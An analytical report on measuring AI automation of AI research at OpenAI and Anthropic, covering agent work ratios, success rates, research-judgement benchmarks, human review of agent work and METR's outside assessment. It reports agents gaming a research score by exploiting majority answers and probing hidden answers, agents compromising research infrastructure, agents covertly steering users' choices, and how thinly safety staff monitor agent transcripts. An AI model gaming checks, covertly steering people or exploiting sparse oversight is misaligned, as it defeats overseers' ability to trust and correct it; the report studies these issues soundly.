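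Even in the biggest projects, agents can have very little choice of direction. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve it, and a computer verified the solution. The run took about 880,000 agent hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays. If a hypothetical research organisation of 1,000 people did this in a month with 20 working days, the project would add 5.5 to its ratio of agent to human workdays for that month. But people had chosen the problem and stated it precisely long before the agents began.

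Pistillo and colleagues conclude that from now on almost any ratio of agent work to human work will be inflated and will be a poor indicator of how far people have handed over control. They are right about the level of the ratio, but a change in it can still be informative alongside other evidence, such as a fall in human corrections per agent hour.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by Epoch AI's six phases. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share, so almost all the growth in agent effort came from other work. This doesn't prove that agents had little influence on plans, because planning takes fewer words than code.

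Technical help from AI seems to have replaced help from colleagues. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as the company knows, they didn't take them to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These changes are among the few signs in either company's figures that people have stopped doing a particular job, though that job was troubleshooting rather than research.

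### OpenAI's doubts about progress

OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its measures of activity. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and computing power is another limit. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

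Events that summer show how weak the link can be. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models it meant to release. From 7 August, it further restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Most of the freed computing power went to other models.

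OpenAI measured its ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday in the middle of that same month. Experiments per person were at a record, while work on the company's newest model was under heavy restrictions. Some of the agents' work may have gone into making the research systems safer, which was valuable, but the ratio didn't show that an important part of the research had slowed down.

### Success rates by task

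OpenAI considers agents' success at researchers' tasks a more direct measure than the amount of code, though harder to develop and validate. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can change the success rate. For example, if agents clearly succeed at 40 out of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 47 and have an uncertain outcome on 13, the success rate is 46% without the uncertain tasks and 40% if they count as failures.

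The November figures cover tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The other 75% of inference and serving tasks includes those an agent completed after a person corrected it once, so the failure rate is probably lower than the 75% given in Udinmwen's article.

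In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If this was still true in October, the 35% of these tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of their successes, so agents succeeded at more than 70% in total, with or without help. These rates fit better with AL3 and AL4 than with AL5.

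In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is what makes this consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day. Suppose a two-day job consists of four independent steps of about four hours each, and an agent has a 46% chance of finishing each one unaided. It would finish the whole job unaided about 4% of the time (0.46⁴). If a researcher checks each step and helps when needed, the job gets done with help on about two of the four steps.

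The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would make the rates understate the improvement. Researchers may also learn which tasks to avoid, which would make the rates overstate it. The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, a large enough increase that agents have very likely improved, but it was not measured on a fixed set of tasks.

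### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The company had a little over 3,500 employees that October, so there were between eight and nine agents per employee. OpenAI's ratio of 5.7, discussed above, works out to about two agents per person.

Anthropic may use more agents than OpenAI, but the two figures are not comparable because Anthropic counts agents at a given moment and OpenAI counts hours of running time. An agent that is open but waiting for a reply might be included in Anthropic's count but not in OpenAI's. In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of the time waiting. If the same were true of all 30,000 agents, only 6,000 would be working at any moment, or 1.7 per employee, slightly below OpenAI's figure. But many of the 30,000 may run with no person to wait for, which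 would raise the figure. Counting only employees who do research or engineering would also raise it, since many at Anthropic do neither.

The number also doesn't show how the agents are organised. Thirty thousand agents could be 30,000 separate jobs, each requested by a person, or 300 jobs, each with a main agent that has started 99 helpers. In the second case, people gave far fewer instructions and the main agents made many more decisions about how to divide the work, which is an important difference for research autonomy.

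People can't follow 30,000 agents as they work, so other AI systems have to do most of the monitoring.

### A product with no hand-written code

The ratings and counts above are averages over thousands of tasks. *Harness engineering* (February 2026), by OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo, describes how people worked on a single project. In late August 2025, his team started with an empty repository and set out to build an internal software product without typing any code. Codex wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the team's own tools.

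After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Three engineers had begun the project, and the team later grew to seven. They had merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per working day, with an average of almost 700 lines per pull request. Lopopolo estimated that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and people might have written a shorter program.

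AI wrote 100% of the code. The engineers decided what to build, turned users' feedback into criteria that a change had to meet, and checked the outcomes. They spent much of their time on the "harness", the tools, documentation and automatic checks that surround the agent. When Codex got stuck, they asked what it was missing and had it build that. For example, they gave it a way to open the application in a browser and look at its logs, so that it could reproduce bugs and confirm its fixes. Single runs sometimes lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

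Review by the engineers was optional, and over time they left almost all of it to agents. Codex copied bad patterns already in the code. For a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up, until it wrote its standards into the repository and had agents do the cleaning regularly. A count of merged code would have included both the bad patterns and the changes that removed them.

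On the automation scale, most of the building was probably at AL4, with some routine maintenance close to AL5. Product decisions were much lower. Lopopolo warned that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in their codebase. OpenAI's 25% success rate for inference and serving code supports the warning. Agents probably do better in a new codebase that engineers designed for them than in older software that has to be extremely fast.

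Some AI research is very similar to this project. Research teams need data pipelines, dashboards and tools for running experiments, which they could build in the same way. Speeding up training code is also fairly similar, because an agent can run the code and time it.

Other research is harder to check, and a better harness can't easily fix that. The product team could say in advance what a working feature would do, but a researcher testing whether a new training method improves a model's mathematics doesn't know what the result should be. A higher test score may come from luck or from leaked test questions. Even timing is not a safe check by itself, since Mythos Preview recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

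## Tests of research judgement and completed research projects

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, but that share doesn't measure how well Claude chooses what to try or interprets results. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tested these skills more directly. AI now matches or beats experts on several research problems where people set the goal and a computer scores each attempt, but it does much worse at judging ideas that nobody has tried yet.

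### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

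This doesn't make Mythos Preview 13 times better than a person. Speed-ups multiply, so 52 times is slightly less than three fourfold improvements in a row (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get with more time. It warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so real training runs wouldn't speed up this much. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, because every model started from the same code.

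The test mostly measures execution. Anthropic chose the goal, the measure of success and the checks that a solution must pass. Claude chooses which changes to make, but it can time each one and drop it if it doesn't help. Bad guesses do little harm, so an agent can do well by making many quick attempts, even with mediocre judgement about which to make first. A researcher deciding whether to use a month's computing power on a new training method can't make many quick attempts.

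### An open problem with a score

Claude had more freedom in a project from April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

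The score was the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working 800 cumulative hours and using about $18,000 of computing and model use. They proposed and tested their own hypotheses, and shared findings and code with each other. Several succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. The comparison is somewhat uneven because 800 hours is far more than two people work in a week, and the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones.

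People still made the most important choices. They built the scoring system and, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most safety research lacks. They also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. In a second run without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 69%, which was almost three times the human baseline but roughly 30 points less than with the directions.

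The agents did worse when the guidance was more detailed and set a fixed workflow, and much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance for them to carry out. Those ideas again clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. The agents were better at responding to results than at predicting which ideas would succeed.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively. The agents in the second run could already do this to some extent, since they still beat the human baseline, but nearly all of them proposed the same few directions.

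People also had to judge the results, because the agents gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Agents also worked out hidden answers by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and comparing the scores. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

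The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so part of the 97% may come from fitting their methods to the test questions, even without cheating. Such fitting can't account for the whole result, because the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on a new maths dataset and 47% on a coding one. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the coding results worse.

The results didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, performance improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it was one that had recovered 78% on the original task. The best method may therefore never have been tested at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the small gain was partly due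 to the simple way they extracted the larger model's opinions, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

Anthropic suggests that testing many ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuitive sense of which ideas will work. That is plausible when each training run takes less than two hours, as it did here, and a computer can score the outcome. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, but the paper again measured success with benchmarks.

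### Choosing experiments with a limited budget

When computing time is scarce, an agent can't rely on running many experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments under a fixed budget. The model being tested describes each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't raise its score.

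The test has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, each with 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and who had the same budget and coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

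The main score is a "compute multiplier". If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's and ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result.

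In TasteVal, models also get a reliable score after every experiment, which researchers often don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never attempted this harder version, so it is unclear how much they would have struggled.

Experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This may do no harm on tasks with little noise, but in larger projects a researcher could spend months building on an improvement that was due to chance.

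Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and most of them combined existing methods, as the better models did. The result therefore isn't clear evidence of a limit of current AI. The tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours of computing may be too little to make it worthwhile.

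### The next step in a real investigation

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on its own researchers' work. It examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

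Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Most of that gap could come from how Anthropic selected the moments. Suppose a person and a model each independently make a good choice 70% of the time, and the judge tosses a coin when both choices are good or both are bad. At moments where the person chose badly, the model wins 85% of the time, because it wins outright in 70% of cases and wins half of the other 30% by coin toss. At moments where the person chose well, the model can win only by coin toss, which happens 35% of the time.

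The 64% therefore doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If d is the share of moments at which researchers take a detour, and all other moments are like the 127 strong ones, Claude's overall win rate is

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If researchers take a detour at 10% of moments, Claude wins about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if they took detours at 68% of moments, which seems very unlikely for skilled researchers. These estimates are rough because many real moments are neither detours nor especially strong choices.

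Hindsight probably widens the gap further, because the judge knows how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody tried the model's proposal. The judge is therefore comparing an untested proposal with a known failure at detours and with a known success at strong moments.

The increase from 51% for Opus 4.5 to 64% for Mythos Preview, or about 17 more wins, is more useful than either number alone. All the models were tested on the same 129 moments, so the selection can't explain why newer ones did better. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about six points, so the 13-point rise is probably real. The Claude judge might favour the way newer Claude models write, although its verdicts at the strong moments show that it doesn't automatically favour Claude.

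Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a series of such decisions. But in every session the researcher had already decided what to investigate, so the test covers only choices made within an investigation.

### Judging proposals before anyone tries them

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) came closer to that earlier choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

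Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time, which is the human baseline. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as 41%. Random guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so the ranking of models means little.

Being good at other work doesn't seem to be enough to do well on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general agent tests, but both scored near chance. Fable 5 did improve with more thinking, from 48% at low effort to 60% at its highest setting.

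Part of the problem is that models focus too much on the question at the top of each proposal, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to give much weight to how well a proposal answered it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done very badly on the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, models improved by 17 points. This looks more like following prompts too literally than a complete lack of research judgement.

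Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which introduces a separate test of 502 two-choice questions, asks each question in both orders and counts it as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that always picks the first option would average 50% across the two orders but score zero under this rule.

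The human answers are not fully reliable either. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, but they also disagreed about whether techniques would work and how to weigh importance against difficulty. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The 77% therefore measures how often people share a quick but confident impression, and some of those shared impressions may be wrong.

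### Why the tests disagree

TasteVal puts Opus 5.5 ahead of the best human attempts, while TASTE puts most leading models close to chance. Both results can be right because the tests use different standards. TasteVal measures whether an experiment improves the score, while TASTE measures whether a model agrees with a researcher, and nobody carried out the TASTE proposals to see which would have produced better research. A model could therefore fail TASTE by having better judgement than the researchers, but its errors with prompts and order make that an unlikely explanation for most of its failures.

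TasteVal also gives models feedback, so a model can start with a poor idea, see a bad score and change course, whereas in TASTE it gets one guess. The weak-to-strong project fits this explanation, since its agents did very well when they could adjust to results and much worse when they had to commit to ideas in advance.

In another part of TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The best models closed only about half of the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Models' ability to predict results is improving far more slowly than the compute multiplier, and someone choosing between untested proposals has little besides such predictions to rely on.

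It may also be a mistake to treat human preferences as the correct answer. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and some current results, then compared the directions the models chose with those the human authors had proposed. They recorded differences without counting them as errors, and found that some of the ways models' preferences differed from the human authors' were shared across models. A company that let thousands of agents choose their own directions might therefore explore fewer ideas than it expected, even if it used several models.

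## Figures on human review

AI's research judgement is still uneven, so it matters how carefully people check its work. Companies have published very little about this, and the few available figures are easy to confuse because "review" can mean three different activities.

| Activity | Who reads | What they read | Best-known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | An engineer | A proposed change, before it merges | Google's 75% of new code, "approved by engineers" |
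| Automated code review | An AI model | A proposed change, before it merges | Would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents |
| Safety review | Safety staff | Transcripts of agents' work that automated monitors have flagged | About 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists pull-request reviews and transcript monitoring under separate headings, with the reviews among the measures that can block an action.

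### What engineers approve

In October 2024 Pichai said that engineers "reviewed and accepted" Google's AI-generated code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. By April 2026 the wording was "approved by engineers", as Kanchwala reported. The Decoder wrote that human developers had "reviewed" the code, a natural reading of "approved", although an engineer can approve a change without reading much of it.

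The work described as "approved by engineers" had also changed. In 2024, much of Google's AI-generated code came from autocomplete, so an engineer had looked at each suggestion before a colleague reviewed the whole change. An agent can produce hundreds of lines before anyone looks at them. For that code, "approved by engineers" could mean that both the person who assigned the task and a colleague reviewed the result, or that only one of them did.

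The phrase also describes a requirement for merging code more than the outcome of review. If Google merges only changes that an engineer has approved, then engineers have approved 100% of its merged code, however closely they read it. The count excludes the changes they rejected.

Neither Google's announcements nor Anthropic's figures on merged code show how long engineers spend on each change, how much of it they read or how often they send it back, all of which would be more useful to know. The closest figure to a rejection rate is the 37% acceptance rate for Google's autocomplete in 2024, but declining a one-line suggestion while typing is very different from rejecting a colleague's finished change.

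Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. It doesn't give the rate, and the trend covers interventions while Claude is working, not the review afterwards. Fewer corrections could mean that Claude writes better code or that staff read it less carefully. Claude's rising success rate can't show which explanation is right, because it also depends on how often people correct Claude.

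Anthropic's statement that human code review has become "a new bottleneck" is better evidence that people there still do some real reviewing, because changes wouldn't pile up if engineers approved each one immediately. But if there are enough changes, even superficial reviews can create a backlog.

Some arithmetic shows the pressure on reviewers. The average time they can give each line is

review time per line = total review time / lines reviewed

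Anthropic hasn't published how many hours its engineers spend on review, so outsiders can't tell whether each line of code now gets less attention, or how much less. Suppose an engineer spent four hours a week on review in 2024, and the amount of code to review has since grown eightfold, in line with the code Anthropic merges per engineer. Giving each line as much attention as before would take 32 hours a week. If the engineer spends eight hours, each line gets a quarter of the attention it used to. That may be reasonable for a mechanical change that repeats the same edit 500 times, but it would be worrying for new training code.

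Some indirect signs suggest that approval can become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also describe a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. The trial tested research decisions rather than code review, and the 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

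Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, repeats the term "approval fatigue" for when people facing a long series of requests start agreeing to all of them. The post is a short commentary with no measurements of its own. Its most useful point is that a company's compliance records can look the same after its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

### What the automated reviewer would have caught

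Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached users.

All of these bugs caused incidents, so Anthropic's engineers had let every one of them through, including the two thirds that the automated reviewer did not catch. The result therefore shows what the automated reviewer could add to the checks Anthropic had at the time, but provides very little evidence of how it compares with a human reviewer.

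Suppose proposed changes contain 1,000 bugs, human reviewers find 900, and the other 100 cause incidents (all numbers in this example are invented). The automated reviewer finds 33 of those 100. Nobody has tested it on the 900 that people found, so it might find 850 of them or only 300.

| Who reviews | Bugs that get through if AI finds 850 of the 900 | If AI finds 300 of the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 100 |
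| People and AI | 67 | 67 |
| AI only | 117 | 667 |

Anthropic's result is the same in both columns. It is a good reason to add the automated reviewer, provided engineers don't read less carefully because they expect Claude to find the mistakes. It doesn't show whether a company could safely drop human review.

The published result also lacks a false-alarm rate. A reviewer that objected to every change would flag every bug, but engineers would soon ignore it. Engineers will probably look at all of Claude's objections if it raises one doubtful objection for every useful one, but if it raises fifty, "would have caught" overstates the result, because someone also has to act on the warning.

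The figure may not carry over to the code Anthropic merges now. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching mistakes that excellent engineers had missed, which suggests that people wrote much of the faulty code. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code it reviewed. The retrospective analysis can't show whether Claude is better or worse at finding its own mistakes than other people's. It could be worse if whatever led it to write a bug also leads it to overlook the bug, or better if its own code is more familiar.

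The analysis also covers a product, where a serious bug tends to cause a visible failure. A bug in research code may only make a worthless training method look slightly better than it is, in which case nobody records an incident and an analysis like this one would not include the bug.

### Fifty transcripts a week

The smallest number in this area comes from Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, who estimated in November 2026 how much of Anthropic's internal agent activity safety staff read. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so they worked it out from two other figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and they flag one to two in every thousand:

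total transcripts = flagged transcripts / share flagged

If two transcripts per thousand are flagged, 100,000 flagged transcripts a week means a total of 50 million. If one per thousand is flagged, the total is 100 million. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of them. That is one in every one to two million of all transcripts (0.00005% to 0.0001%), and about one in 2,000 of the flagged ones.

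Each input is approximate. Anthropic's "on the order of 50" could easily mean 30 or 100. The counts come from Anthropic's August risk report and the flagging rate from its September measurements, so they may cover slightly different periods. Both cover only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. But even if people read ten times as many transcripts as Anthropic reported and the true total was only a tenth of 50 million, the share would still be only 0.01%.

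The definition of a transcript matters more. For a company of about 3,500 people, 50 to 100 million transcripts a week is about 14,000 to 29,000 per employee, which is more conversations than anyone has with an agent. If Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents ran all week, they would add up to about five million agent hours, or an average of three to six minutes per transcript. Most transcripts are probably short pieces of automated work, unless the count of 30,000 misses many of the agents on this platform. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents. If every sub-agent has its own transcript, a single request from one person could add dozens to the total.

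According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's reporting implies a larger share, with between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding-agent transcripts (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000) going on to further review. That range falls between the share of transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag and the share that its staff read, so the two companies may be counting at different stages, and the difference isn't good evidence that OpenAI's staff read more.

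### Why this isn't the share of code that people review

Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. Later in the paper they specify "dedicated human safety review", which is much narrower than human review in general. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much agent-written code people check.

Suppose agents at a company produce 10,000 transcripts in a week, and 20 of them lead to one pull request each. Engineers read every line of those pull requests before merging them. Safety staff read one other transcript, in which an agent seemed to be looking for a password. People have then reviewed 100% of the merged code and 0.01% of the transcripts. The transcript figure would still be 0.01% if the engineers had approved all 20 pull requests without opening them.

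Safety staff check whether an agent did something harmful, while engineers check whether the code works and whether others will be able to maintain it. A researcher who spends an afternoon reading and questioning an agent's results is also reviewing its work, but that reading isn't counted in the 50.

Pistillo and colleagues partly blur the distinction between reviewing code and reviewing flagged transcripts. They argue that companies are rapidly easing the bottleneck of human review, and refer to Anthropic's account, in which the bottleneck is code review. But their figures for how little people read are about flagged transcripts. Companies may well be handing over code review too, but these figures aren't evidence of that.

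Safety review can still be useful when people read only a small share of transcripts. Reading 1% of 50 million transcripts a week would mean reading 500,000, which at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 people working full time. Any company with this many agents will have people read a very small share, so the exact share matters much less than whether they read the right transcripts and recognise problems in them.

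There is little public evidence on how reliable human review is. Anthropic says that it almost always reviews transcripts within a week of the agent's work, but this figure measures the delay before review, not the time someone spends reading. Pistillo and colleagues, who want companies to test reviewers with planted flaws, found no published test of this kind. Anthropic had not evaluated its human review step extensively, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

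### The same 75% with careful or nominal review

In a hypothetical example, two companies could truthfully report that AI writes 75% of their new code and that engineers approve all of it, yet review that code very differently.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of merged code | 75% | 75% |
| Merged changes that an engineer approved | 100% | 100% |
| Typical time spent reading a change | 20 minutes | 30 seconds |
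| Changes sent back at least once | 25% | 1% |

Only the first two rows resemble anything Google has published. At company B, the engineers' approval is nominal, and the agents in effect decide what goes into the codebase.

Careless review can raise the AI-written share of code, so an executive who wants a higher percentage could get one by asking for less careful review. Suppose agents submit 300 changes and people submit 100, all the same size. If reviewers approve everything, AI's share is 75%. If they permanently reject a third of the agents' changes and none of the people's, it is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

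The OpenAI team that built a product entirely with Codex said that agents did almost all of the code review. The engineers still checked whether the product worked, which is a sensible substitute for reviewing the code when failures are easy to notice and fix.

In research, even careful code review may not establish whether an experiment's conclusion is right, which is the most important question. An engineer might spend an hour reviewing a script that compares two training methods, find no bugs and correctly approve it, but the worse method could still look better if test questions leaked into the training data.

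## Outside assessment and proposals for better reporting

Almost all the figures so far come from companies reporting on themselves. In autumn 2026 METR, which tests what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Much of METR's best evidence is secret, but its assessment is still the closest thing to an independent check on these numbers, and it helps explain what researchers want companies to report instead.

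### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free AI usage, most of which went towards analysing the data.

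The team also saw scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway through the project.

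Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose any removals and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the question.

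### About twice the earlier pace

METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was "around twice" as fast as its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to "most", but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

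The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising) |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
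| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Someone who gives more weight to the wider set of models would put the acceleration near the bottom of METR's range.

Mowshowitz thinks that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had been steady except for a single jump at Mythos. A single jump can look like an acceleration if the period is short. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, progress that year is 1.9 times the old rate, but the next year it may be back to 10 points. Adding recent unreleased internal models makes this explanation less likely, according to Mowshowitz, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to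 about 1.9.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff hadn't expected such a large effect. Neither had Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's staff evidently didn't set out to support a dramatic conclusion they already held, but readers can't see most of the evidence that changed their minds.

METR also guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) isn't the explanation, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times. Even the general direction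 of METR's reasoning is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate.

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks agents handle best. The estimate is therefore much weaker evidence of progress on work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction.

### How eight times the code fits with twice the pace

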